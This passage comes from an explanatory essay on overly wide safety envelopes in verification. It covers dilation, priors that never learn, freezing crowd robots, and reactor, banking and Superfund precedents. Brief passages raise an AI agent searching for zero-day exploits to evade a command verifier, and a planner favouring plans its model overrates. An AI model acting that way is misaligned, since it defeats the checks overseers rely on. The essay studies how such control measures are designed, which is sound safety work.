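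The gap grows with the number of steps. Suppose there are ten stretches, and the unknown can make one of them fully dangerous only by making the others safe. The real probability of a crash is at most 10 per cent, but assuming the worst case separately for each stretch gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. A similar gap appears when several teams each add a safety factor for the same uncertainty and the factors multiply.

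Verifiers deliberately make models too wide. A robust Markov decision process is a step-by-step model with a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one exact value for each transition. Its set is called rectangular if the choice of probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in any other. In the tyre example, the possible pairs of risks lie on a line from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1). The smallest rectangular set that contains this line is a square, and its worst corner, (0.1, 0.1), is not on the line.

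Rectangularity makes the calculation feasible. The verifier can start at the last step, find the worst case in each state once, and work backwards, as in the induction for credal sets. Without rectangularity, the worst choice in one state can depend on the choices in all the others. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that even calculating a fixed plan's worst-case value is then NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Interval Markov decision processes are rectangular because each state has its own intervals.

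A rectangular model remains sound because it includes every case in which the steps share an unknown, and sometimes it gives an equally tight bound. The robot that crosses a road in two moves, each with a success probability between 0.6 and 0.9, has the same worst case whether or not both moves share one unknown, because 0.6 is the worst value for both. The bound becomes looser when the same value of an unknown does harm at one step and helps at another.

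The opposite mistake, assuming that θ stays the same when it can change, is more dangerous. If the driver changes the tyres between the pass and the valley, θ can be 1 on the pass and 0 in the valley, and 0.19 is the correct bound. A team that wants to use the lower bound has to show that the unknown stays the same.

### Evidence that widens the range

Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in 1993 that, with credal sets, new information can widen the range of probabilities for an event instead of narrowing it as people expect, whatever the information turns out to be. They called this dilation.

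Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose probability of landing heads, *q*, could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. Now a reliable observer reports that the two coins match. The probability that both are heads is *q*/2 and that both are tails is (1 − *q*)/2, so the probability of a match is 1/2 for every *q*. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is therefore (*q*/2)/(1/2) = *q*. If the observer instead reports that the coins differ, the probability is 1 − *q*. Either report therefore replaces an exactly known probability with one that could be anything from 0 to 1.

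Suppose a specification permits a gamble if the upper probability of losing is at most 60 per cent. A bet on the fair coin passes before the report but fails after it, because the upper probability of losing rises to 1. Everybody knows this in advance, so a planner that follows the rule does better by avoiding the report.

The wide range is partly justified, though, because once someone knows that the coins match, the result of the fair coin does depend on the unknown bias. A person who suspects that the second coin nearly always lands heads now has a reason to bet on heads. The trouble comes from making a new worst-case decision after the report. The plan "bet on heads whatever the observer reports" loses with probability exactly 1/2 for every *q*. The infra-Bayesian update is designed to keep decisions consistent with such a plan.

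Dilation also occurs with ordinary instruments such as medical tests. A test has a sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and a specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. If these add up to exactly 1, the result contains no information. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) proves that a test always causes dilation if and only if the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity include one that adds up to 1 and one that doesn't.

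The same condition applies to a sensor in a car. Suppose the probability that a shape in the road is a person is exactly 10 per cent, and the car has a second sensor that nobody has validated. Its sensitivity and specificity might both be 90 per cent, or both 50 per cent, which would make it worthless. The probability becomes 10 to 50 per cent if the sensor signals a person, and 1.2 to 10 per cent if it signals that nobody is there. Both signals widen the range, and neither lowers its upper end. A planner that uses only the upper probability of harm will therefore stop more often because of this sensor. If the sensor is worthless, half of its readings on a clear road will be false alarms.

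Refusing to let an unvalidated sensor declare the road clear is sensible, so the main drawback of dilation here is the extra stops, which validating the sensor would remove. In general, a team can rule out dilation by proving that the new information and the event in question are independent under every distribution in the set.

*Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, by Bradley and Steele, explores two remedies for dilation: changing the rule for updating a credal set and excluding the sets that dilate. Excluding sets is risky for a safety case because the team would be choosing sets for convenience instead of for what they contain.

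### Priors that never learn

A bounding model can also fail to narrow at all. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this belief inertia and describes it and dilation as famous problems with credal sets.

Suppose a team knows nothing about how often a detector misses an obstacle, and wants its credal set to reflect that. The team includes every prior from a common family in which each prior works like a record of *m* imaginary misses and *d* imaginary detections. If the team then sees *k* misses in *n* real frames, the probability of a miss in the next frame under that prior is (*m* + *k*)/(*m* + *d* + *n*).

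After 100 real frames without a miss, a prior with one imaginary miss and one imaginary detection gives a probability of a miss of 1/102, or about 1 per cent. A prior with 10,000 imaginary misses and one imaginary detection still gives 99 per cent. After a million real frames without a miss, that prior would also give about 1 per cent, but one with a hundred million imaginary misses would give 99 per cent. Because the set includes priors with any number of imaginary misses, the upper probability of a miss stays at 1 however much data the team collects.

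The statistician Peter Walley's remedy was to fix the total number of imaginary frames, *s*. After *k* misses in *n* frames, the probability of a miss then lies between *k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). Before any data, the range is still 0 to 1. After 100 frames without a miss, the upper end is 2 per cent if *s* is 2, but 91 per cent if *s* is 1,000. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 198 clean frames if *s* is 2 and 99,000 if *s* is 1,000. Data can't determine the right value of *s*, because *s* reflects how much evidence the team would need to narrow the range, which it must decide before seeing any.

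Wilks's formula avoids belief inertia by discarding every miss rate that would have made the record of no misses unlikely. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail avoids it by discarding improbable theories. Both methods narrow the model only because someone has accepted a small chance of error.

An agent can't learn about an unknown quantity if its model lets that quantity change at every step. This is why the bandit agent that Aryal and colleagues tested would never have switched options, no matter how often the other one gave a reward.

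### Robots that freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem" in crowds. Once a robot's surroundings are complicated enough, its planner allows for so many possibilities that it classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a clear path usually exists.

The simplest cause is that predictions spread out over time. A pedestrian who may walk in any direction at 1.4 m/s can be anywhere within 1.4 m after one second and within 4.2 m after three, a circle of 55 m². The researchers later tested robots in a 20 m² area of a cafeteria, where a robot moving at 0.3 m/s needed 20 seconds to cover the 6 m to its goal. Long before the robot arrived, a single pedestrian could have been anywhere in the area.

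Better predictions of each person don't solve the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows everybody's path exactly. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap and goes around them or gives up, even though they would move aside. Because the planner wrongly assumes that nobody reacts to the robot, even a zero-width envelope around each person's expected path would block it.

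Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this over about three months in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. They sent a robot through the lunchtime crowd in 488 recorded runs. An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was giving way, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

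- A planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs.
- A planner that expected people and robot to make room for each other was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs.
- The same planner with added predictions of where people were heading was unsafe in 19 per cent of 108 runs.
- A cautious planner that drove straight ahead, and only at speeds it judged safe, was never unsafe.

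The first planner was dangerous because it was too cautious about people. It found no safe path through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The model described this danger less well than the danger of hitting people. In crowds of more than 0.55 people per square metre, the planner was unsafe over 80 per cent of the time.

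The last planner got its perfect record differently, by stopping whenever the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre and waiting until enough people had left. The researchers therefore have no runs for it at higher average densities, where they also tested the other planners. They also report that a stationary robot confuses people, who can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them.

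These results come from one cafeteria and one robot, and the researchers had designed the planners that did best. The operator had to judge when to intervene and, as far as the paper shows, knew which planner was running. But the gap between 63 and 19 per cent is large, and the planner without predictions of people's destinations still did much better than the one that ignored cooperation.

The cooperative planners did well because they relied on people to make way, and most people do. A verifier can't rely on this in a bounding model unless someone shows that people *always* make way, or establishes a limit on how often they don't. A distracted teenager or a blind diner is enough to make "always" false. The robot freezes if it doesn't assume that people will make way, but the cooperative planner, which did assume it, was still unsafe in almost one run in five.

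*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing to overly conservative predictions whose union blocks every move, and agrees with earlier work that a robot needs a model of joint collision avoidance. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that identifies pedestrians who might cause the robot to freeze, works out the zone where that would happen, and steers around it. This keeps the robot moving but doesn't help if the zone lies across the only route.

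*CoCoNav* (2026) goes back to explicit bounds, using conformal prediction to put margins around predicted paths. One part of the system proposes moves and another checks whether they are safe, so the planner doesn't treat the margins as fixed walls. The paper also notes that prediction errors change as the crowd changes, which makes the assumptions behind older safety guarantees hard to meet. Separating the two parts can make a safe move easier to find, but there is no safe move if the margins cover everything.

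### Flaws that nobody has found

Zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers don't yet know about, force the same choice between an unsound model and a vacuous one as brake failure does. Suppose someone wants a modest guarantee that while an AI agent uses a computer, a screen will always correctly show which programs are running. Any command the agent gives might exploit a zero-day and make the screen wrong. A model that assumes there are no such flaws is probably unsound, because large programs nearly always have some. If the model instead allows for a flaw anywhere, it has to allow any command to do anything, so the verifier blocks every command.

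A verifier can check single actions more easily than the whole machine. To approve a state of the computer, it would need to know that the computer has no flaws, but to approve a command, it needs to show only that the command is extremely unlikely to exploit one. It might approve copying a short text file with a small program proven correct, but it wouldn't approve opening a complicated document in a large office program. If developers also reject doubtful commands during training, the agent should learn to prefer simple ones.

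How much this helps depends on how much of the work simple commands can do. An agent that does nothing would pass every check, but people want agents that install software, read email and browse websites, and these tasks require processing material that an attacker may have written.

A ceiling on the probability of an exploit would make the model less restrictive, as it did for brake failure. But exploits, unlike brake failures, may result from an attacker or a capable agent searching for flaws, so a rate measured in ordinary use doesn't limit the probability of an exploit during such a search. Formally verified software can support a stronger claim, but only about the verified parts.

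### When doing nothing does harm

A model that is too wide does more harm when refusing to act is unsafe. Refusing is almost always safe for the parked car, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a robot that freezes in a doorway during a fire blocks the exit. An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, so a controller's refusal to act also affects the grid.

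Whether the verifier detects the problem depends on the specification. In his 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple gives the example of a specification that limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Under this definition, doing nothing can never count as harm. The thesis also asks for specifications that focus on harm from within the system. That is reasonable if a person takes over when the AI declines to act, but less so if the AI has replaced that person.

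It also isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means. For a car travelling towards an obstacle, it could mean leaving the pedals as they are, braking to a halt, or handing control to the passenger. These choices lead to different outcomes, and so to different verdicts on the same plan.

Dalrymple's definition helps to prevent needless refusals by comparing the AI with inaction under the same resolution of the unknowns. Suppose that in bad weather the risk of harm is 10 per cent if the AI acts and 12 per cent if it doesn't, and in good weather 1 and 3 per cent. In either weather, the AI lowers the risk by 2 points. A verifier that compared the AI's worst case with the best case for inaction would conclude that the AI might raise the risk from 3 to 10 per cent. This is the same error as choosing a separate worst case for each step, except that the unknowns are resolved separately for action and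 inaction.

The thesis also refers to minimax weighted expected regret, a decision rule that accounts for the loss from inaction. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in the same situation. Suppose staying at home means a loss of 20 units whatever happens, and driving means no loss if the brakes work and a loss of 100 if they fail. A worst-case planner compares 100 with 20 and stays at home. The regret for driving is 80 if the brakes fail, and the regret for staying at home is 20 if they work, so a planner that minimises the largest regret also stays at home.

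The weighted rule multiplies each regret by the plausibility of the situation. If brake failure has a weight of 0.1 and working brakes a weight of 1, the largest weighted regret is 8 for driving and 20 for staying at home, so the planner drives. But the team introduced a bounding model because it couldn't give brake failure a probability, and choosing the weight requires a similar judgement.

When the verifier rejects the main controller of a moving system, control usually passes to a backup controller, which is expected to perform worse, according to Dalrymple's thesis. A wide model makes this happen more often. If a car drives at 20 m/s under the main controller and 10 m/s under the backup, and the verifier rejects the main controller on 30 per cent of the route, each kilometre takes an average of 65 seconds instead of 50. If the verifier rejects the main controller everywhere, each kilometre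 takes 100 seconds, the same as with the backup alone.

### Why people stop using a system that refuses

In the same thesis's section on applications, Dalrymple writes that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute" for less safe alternatives. If a car that is provably safe on ice travels at 10 m/s all year, most people will drive themselves. If only one traveller in ten accepts the slow car, it can prevent at most about a tenth of the crashes, even if it never crashes.

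Part of the programme was meant to answer the claim that nobody would use provably safe AI because the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead. Dalrymple wanted an organisation to keep a provably safe system in production. He also gave a rough threshold for when rival countries and companies would have an incentive to agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees. He thought the approach would have to be achievable within 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. The threshold comes from a simplified game-theoretic model. It is low, but a system whose verifier rejects nearly everything would still fail to meet it.

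People who can't replace a system that blocks too much may override it. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands a day, and the verifier blocks 2 per cent of them because it can't rule out that they exploit a flaw. If one command in ten million does exploit a flaw, there is a real attack about once every 27 years, and about 200,000 false alarms for each one. Reading every warning carefully is nearly always wasted effort, so an operator may start clicking "allow" each time. That is the right choice 199,999 times out of 200,000, but the system then gives no protection.

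A narrower model with a few gaps can prevent more harm than a wide one with none. A verifier that would stop every dangerous action stops only half of them if people switch it off half the time. One that misses a tenth of them stops nine tenths if it stays on. The comparison assumes that both systems face the same dangers, so it fails if an attacker or a planner can find the gaps.

Designers override their own systems too. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that when the car detected an emergency, its software suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software relied on predictions, not on a bounding model, but a bounding model that is too wide would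 create the same incentive to add a delay. A car moving at about 19 m/s travels about 19 m in that second, and the verifier in the running example would have rejected the plan "wait one second, then brake".

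## What happened where regulators accepted conservative models?

Regulators relied on deliberately pessimistic models for nuclear reactors, bank trading and toxic-waste sites long before anyone proposed them for AI. In each field, researchers later tried to find out how pessimistic the models were and whether they erred on the safe side.

### Reactors: a model made of pessimistic rules

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tube around the fuel, becomes too hot and brittle. The US rule for such accidents, 10 CFR 50.46, limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and the calculated oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness. Operators have to use a model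 to show that a reactor would stay within these limits, because nobody can test it by breaking the largest pipe of a working power station.

At first the regulator accepted only one kind of model, built to the specifications in Appendix K of the regulations. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, shows that most of them were still in force in August 2026. They include these assumptions:

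- The reactor has been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, unless the operator can justify a smaller allowance for instrument error.
- The fission products give off 1.2 times the heat stated in a draft standard from 1971 for a reactor that has been running for ever.
- Pipes of every size up to the largest can break completely and instantly.
- The most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling.
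- Once the most effective kind of boiling has stopped at some point on the fuel, it doesn't return there while the reactor is emptying, even if the calculated conditions would justify it.

Where the pessimistic choice isn't obvious, the modeller has to look for it. For example, the model must assume either that the coolant pumps have jammed or that they spin freely, whichever gives the higher cladding temperature. The result is a single calculated temperature meant to be an upper bound on the real one.

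### How pessimistic the model was

The size of the margin is clearest for decay heat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K* compares the values required by Appendix K with a calculation from fundamental nuclear data. One hundred seconds after shutdown, the required value is 4.3 per cent of operating power, while the calculation gives 3.0 per cent for a typical fuel assembly. Over the first 10,000 seconds, the required value is between a third and almost a half higher than the calculated one.

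The factor of 1.2 accounts for only about half of the difference at 100 seconds. The 20 per cent it adds was the largest error in the 1971 draft's table of uncertainties for any time up to about four months after shutdown. The rule applies the factor to a figure that was already 19 per cent above the calculated one.

Experiments also showed that the ban on returning to effective boiling was pessimistic. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, researchers simulated a large pipe break in a small working reactor. Linebarger reports that in two of these tests water rewetted the cladding throughout the core, which limited its peak temperature. His analysis indicated that the same would probably happen in a large commercial reactor, so safety calculations were more conservative than previously thought. The models he compared with the data gave only conservative predictions of cladding temperature,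 and he wrote that they would have to improve before they could give best estimates.

Some critics suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the cladding had helped cool it, though other tests indicated that this effect was minor. In 2002, NRC staff recommended keeping the ban because few experiments had covered rewetting at this stage. They recommended dropping another rule, which required models to assume that only steam cools the fuel while water is rising through the core at less than an inch per second, because many tests on a wide range of fuel designs had contradicted it. The staff would give up a pessimistic assumption only where there was a lot of evidence against it.

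### Why the Commission allowed realistic models

The rules began to loosen in 1983, when NRC staff announced that they would let companies use statistics to justify relaxing any pessimistic assumption that Appendix K did not require. A larger change came with the final rule in the Federal Register (1988), which lets an operator use a realistic model of the accident if the operator compares it with experiments, estimates its uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. The Commission considered the 95th percentile of the calculated temperature adequate for showing this. Many companies have since run their computer model 59 times with randomly drawn inputs, the number of runs Wilks's formula gives for such a claim. These runs cover only the uncertainties that the company has put into the model.

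The Commission justified the change by citing research showing that cladding would stay much cooler than Appendix K models calculated. It said the overestimated temperatures were restricting how some reactors could run, and that a 5 per cent increase in power would save replacement energy with a present value of $18 million to $127 million per plant. One commenter objected that the rule was illegal because its only basis was cost, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The Commission answered that Appendix K's margins had "served the public well in 1974", when little was known, but that keeping them would use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere.

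It also argued that the margins could do harm, because being pessimistic about one accident made it harder to guard against another. Restrictions on how power was distributed in the core made it harder for fuel designers to reduce the number of neutrons hitting the wall of the reactor vessel. Neutrons make the steel brittle, and a brittle vessel may crack if cold water enters while it is under pressure. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator had already asked the industry for more realistic models of small leaks, which are more likely than large breaks, because understanding them better was a safety goal in itself.

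The Commission estimated that the choice between the two kinds of model had little effect on public risk, because large breaks are so unlikely. It left the temperature and oxidation limits unchanged and let operators keep using Appendix K indefinitely, as 17 of the 21 commenters on that question had recommended.

### Assumptions that were not conservative

The original Appendix K listed the Dougall–Rohsenow formula as an acceptable way to estimate how quickly heat passes from the cladding to a mixture of steam and water. Later research showed that under some conditions the formula overestimated cooling, which is an error in the dangerous direction. The Federal Register notice still allowed operators to keep it in models that the Commission had already approved, because those models were very pessimistic overall. The Commission knew this from comparing them with its own best-estimate programs,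 which are designed to predict what will happen.

Under this permission, operators had to stop using the formula where it overestimated cooling if they changed an approved model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F (28°C) or more. Without this condition, they could have removed the margin and kept the error it compensated for.

The rule on reporting errors is stricter than one-sided validation. Several commenters asked to report large errors only if they made a model less conservative. The Commission refused, because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. Operators must add the sizes of all errors and changes without letting them cancel. If one error raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, the total is 80°F, and the operator must report within 30 days.

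More problems appeared later. In the slides for the NRC's *Meeting with Stakeholders Regarding Potential Changes to 50.46 Criteria and Evaluation Model* (2002), staff listed three processes that experiments had revealed since 1973 and that Appendix K did not specifically address:

- Emergency water flows down a gap between the reactor vessel's wall and the core, and the weight of the water in the gap pushes water up into the core. Hot metal can boil the water in the gap, which makes the column lighter and slows the refilling.
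- Steam can sweep some of the water out of the gap and through the broken pipe, with the same effect.
- Where the cladding swells like a balloon, fragments of fuel can fall into the wider space, so that more heat is produced there.

All three processes make the cladding hotter. Some of the calculation's uncertainties were also about as large as its overall margin. The staff therefore recommended allowing a more accurate figure for decay heat only in models that accounted for those processes and still showed enough overall margin.

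The accurate replacements also needed checking. Appendix K requires the 1962 Baker–Just equation for the heat released when steam reacts with hot zirconium. A newer formula by Cathcart and Pawel fits the measurements much better and calculates as much heat at 2,307°F as Baker–Just does at 2,200°F. But at high pressure the reaction is faster than the newer formula predicts, so the staff wanted a correction for high pressure. The regulation still specifies Baker–Just and the factor of 1.2.

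The safety limit itself also missed some brittle cladding. In early tests, rings of cladding stayed ductile if their calculated oxidation was below 17 per cent. Around 1980, researchers discovered that where cladding has ballooned and burst, steam trapped inside makes it absorb much more hydrogen, about 2,400 parts per million instead of 400, and that rings from these places could be brittle below the 17 per cent limit. A model could therefore calculate temperature and oxidation correctly and still count brittle cladding as safe. The error is in which states are labelled harmful, and margins in the temperature calculation are not designed to correct it.

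### Banks: counting the days that went too badly

Value-at-Risk is a bank's estimate of the most its trading positions will lose on all but a few days. At the usual 99 per cent level, losses should exceed the estimate on one day in a hundred. Value-at-Risk is therefore an upper bound with a permitted rate of violations, which bankers call exceptions.

Since 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has had supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days. Under the original scheme, a bank's required capital was roughly its average Value-at-Risk, scaled to ten days, times a multiplier that depended on the count.

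| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions on average. If exceptions are independent, it has an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone, while a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44 per cent chance of staying in it. The green zone has no minimum number of exceptions, so a bank with none for ten years remains in it.

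Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, collected daily figures from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Over 7,354 trading days, the banks had two exceptions, where accurate models would have had about 74. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79 per cent.

The test's failure to account for width does not fully explain this, because a wider bound raises a bank's capital requirement. Capital is proportional to the reported Value-at-Risk, so a bank that reports 50 per cent too much holds 50 per cent more capital, whereas the red-zone penalty adds only a third. If the multiplier were the only penalty, a bank would do better to understate its risk. For example, if daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports 30 per cent too little, it has about 13 exceptions a year and enters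 the red zone, but it still needs 7 per cent less capital than a bank that reports accurately, since 0.7 × 4 is less than 3.

### Competing explanations for the missing exceptions

Extreme caution may be part of the explanation, as Pérignon and colleagues thought. A bank in the red zone also has to expect supervisors to question its model, and they can make the bank change it. Exceptions look bad in an annual report too. A bank that reports too much risk avoids both problems.

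They also suggested that banks underestimate diversification. A bank that adds the Value-at-Risk of two trading desks, each $10 million, reports $20 million. If the desks' results are independent and normally distributed, the right figure is $14.1 million, so the sum is 41 per cent too high. Pérignon and Smith later tested this on large US banks in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk* (2010). They found no systematic underestimate of diversification, but the figures for the separate categories of risk were biased.

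A third explanation is that many banks compared Value-at-Risk with the wrong profits. Value-at-Risk estimates what yesterday's positions could lose if the bank left them unchanged, but these profits also included fees and gains from trading during the day. A bank that lost $11 million on its positions but earned $2 million in fees would record a loss of only $9 million. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2011) found that this practice was widespread and showed that it can lead supervisors to accept bad models.

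If the positions' results were normally distributed, steady income alone could explain the Canadian result of two exceptions in 7,354 days only if daily fees and similar income were about 1.1 times the standard deviation of those results. Several of the explanations probably contributed, and a count of exceptions can't separate their effects.

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that large US banks' reported loss limits were very conservative before the financial crisis. During the crisis, losses exceeded the limits too often and in clusters, because the models adjusted slowly when markets became more volatile. If a bank overstates its risk by half in calm markets and volatility then triples before the model reacts, the reported limit is only half of what it should be, and losses exceed it on about one day in eight. The bank's years of passing the test showed only that its limit was high enough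 for calm markets.

### A test of closeness

The Basel Committee's revised standard of 2019 added a second test, called profit-and-loss attribution. Each day, a trading desk calculates the profit or loss on its unchanged positions twice. One figure comes from the bank's full pricing systems and the other from the simplified pricing in the risk model. Supervisors compare 250 days of both with two statistics:

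- The rank correlation, which measures whether good and bad days fall in the same order, has to be at least 0.80 for the green zone. Below 0.70 the desk is in the red zone.
- The largest gap between the two cumulative curves has to be at most 0.09 for the green zone. Above 0.12 the desk is in the red zone.

A desk in the red zone has to use the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model. The test is two-sided, so a model can fail by overstating risk. If results are normally distributed and the risk model overstates every gain and loss by half, the gap between the curves is about 0.10, outside the green zone. If the model doubles them, the gap is 0.16, in the red zone. Both models would have passed the exception count.

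The new test still leaves banks another way to make their ranges too wide. Both calculations use the day's actual market movements, so the test shows whether the model turns a given movement into the right profit or loss, but not whether the model assumes movements of the right size. A bank that assumes markets are twice as volatile as they are could therefore pass both tests.

### Toxic waste: cautious factors multiplied

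The US Environmental Protection Agency runs Superfund, a programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. To estimate the cancer risk at a site, the agency multiplies several quantities, including the concentration of a chemical, how much soil or water a person takes in, for how many years, and how strongly the chemical causes cancer. It mixes high values with average ones to estimate what it calls a reasonable maximum exposure. Under its standard assumptions from around 1990, for example, an adult of average weight drinks two litres of water a day and lives at the site for 30 years. Using averages of 1.4 litres and nine years instead would cut the estimate by a factor of almost five.

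Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that this method produces estimates far above the high but plausible level the agency was aiming for, because a person or site is rarely extreme in every respect at once.

Suppose the risk is the product of three independent factors, each lognormal (its logarithm follows a normal distribution) with the same spread σ. Setting each factor at its 95th percentile puts its logarithm 1.645σ above the median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the estimated risk is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its median. High and low values partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ. The estimate is therefore 4.935/1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is the 99.8th percentile.

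With σ = 1, the estimate is eight times the product's real 95th percentile. With two factors instead of three, the estimate would be at the 99th percentile, and with five it would be at the 99.99th. The effect is much weaker if one factor varies far more than the others. With spreads of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the estimate is at about the 97.5th percentile. The effect disappears if the three factors always rise and fall together, because their worst values then coincide.

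### What this did to spending

Cautious estimates can put the agency's sites in the wrong order because the overstatement grows with uncertainty, as Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). If every estimate were eight times too high, the order would stay the same. Suppose careful measurements at one site show a risk of 1 in 10,000. At another, the middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, but it depends on three uncertain factors with σ = 1. The cautious estimate for the second site is 139 times the middle one, or about 1 in 720, so the site looks 14 times as dangerous as the first. Its average risk, which takes the uncertainty into account, is about 1 in 22,000, less than half that of the first.

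The agency generally required a clean-up if the estimated lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000, and had discretion if it was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, replaced the cautious inputs with averages and found that a large share of the sites that had needed a clean-up would have moved into the discretionary range.

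*How Costly Is "Clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) also estimated that the clean-up at most of the sites studied would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of more than $100 million per case. The most effective 5 per cent of the spending accounted for more than 99 per cent of the cases prevented. Cautious inputs only partly explain this. The programme's threshold applies to the risk of one exposed individual, so a site where a few people might live some day can require the same clean-up as one with thousands of residents.

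### The case for caution

In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), Adam Finkel disputed the criticism. He argued, among other things, that when uncertainty is large, a few very bad possibilities can make the average very high. For the product of three factors whose logarithms each have a standard deviation of 1, the average is at the 81st percentile. If the logarithm of a risk has a standard deviation above 3.3, the average is above the 95th percentile, so an estimate at the 95th percentile would be too low even for someone who only wanted to minimise the expected number of cases.

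People also differ in how easily a chemical harms them, so a figure that is right for the average person leaves many unprotected. And the calculation omits some dangers, such as chemicals that are more harmful in combination. A margin in the factors the agency includes may compensate for those it leaves out, as it did in the reactor models.

The argument about omissions is hard to use because nobody chose the margin to match the omissions. The reactor staff could calculate how much hotter the cladding gets when fuel fragments move. There is no comparable calculation for an unstudied combination of chemicals, so the margin might be ten times too large or too small.

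### How far the comparison goes

In all three fields, researchers needed a predictive estimate to find out how wide the cautious estimate was. The reactor case shows that a regulator doesn't need the predictive estimate at the start. Appendix K was in use for 14 years before the Commission accepted realistic models as an alternative.

Reactors were an unusually favourable case for conservative models, because the laws of heat and flow were known, the design was fixed, and engineers could test the cladding, pumps and refilling separately in the laboratory. They still found three harmful processes that their list had not covered. Someone bounding the behaviour of an AI system in a city or an economy has no such list of components to test.

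Banks produce a result every trading day and expect two or three exceptions a year, so evidence of overstated risk builds up quickly. An accurate model would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of going four years without an exception. Validating a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would take about 120 years at one result per trading day, because it requires 29,956 clean trials.

Waste sites have no such record. The dispute over Superfund was about how to calculate a risk that nobody could observe. An extra cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 is too small to detect against the roughly 40 per cent chance that an American will develop cancer at some point, so health statistics could hardly ever show that an estimate was too high or too low.

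The cases also differ in whether anyone is looking for weaknesses in the model. A pipe is no more likely to break in a particular way because Appendix K describes that kind of break poorly. But a trader whose limit is set in Value-at-Risk has a reason to choose positions whose risk the model understates, much as a planner favours plans that its world model overrates. The exceptions during the financial crisis aren't a measure of how often traders did this, because markets became more volatile at the same time.

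## How can the envelope be narrowed, and checked while the system runs?

An envelope can be too wide because the model simplifies the system, or because nobody has the evidence to exclude some of what it allows. A more detailed calculation can reduce the width that comes from simplification without new evidence. Where evidence is missing, the team needs to get it, because narrowing the envelope without it may exclude something that can happen.

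### Splitting the model where a proof fails

When a verifier rejects a plan, it can often produce a counterexample, which is a path through the model that ends in harm. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), used these paths to find where a model needs more detail. Their method is a loop:

1. Build a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do.
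2. Check the model. If no path violates the specification, the real system meets it too, and the work is finished.
3. If there is a counterexample, check whether the real system can follow it. If it can, report the flaw.
4. If it can't, find the model state where the real system and the path part ways, split that state so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

Their smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. A coarse model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, the model has to allow a step from "go" to "go", so it contains a path on which the light never turns red again. The real light can't do that, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the path.

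The braking model with 10 m distance bands, 4 m/s speed bands and half-second steps has the same fault. It contains a path on which a braking car stays between 16 and 20 m/s all the way to the obstacle. A real car that brakes at 4 m/s² or more has slowed to at most 18 m/s after half a second and at most 16 m/s after a second. The method would therefore take the state reached after the first step and split it at 18 m/s. Real cars on this path are in the lower half, and only cars in the upper half could still be above 16 m/s half a second later, so the split ends the path there. Other false paths remain, and the loop removes them in turn.

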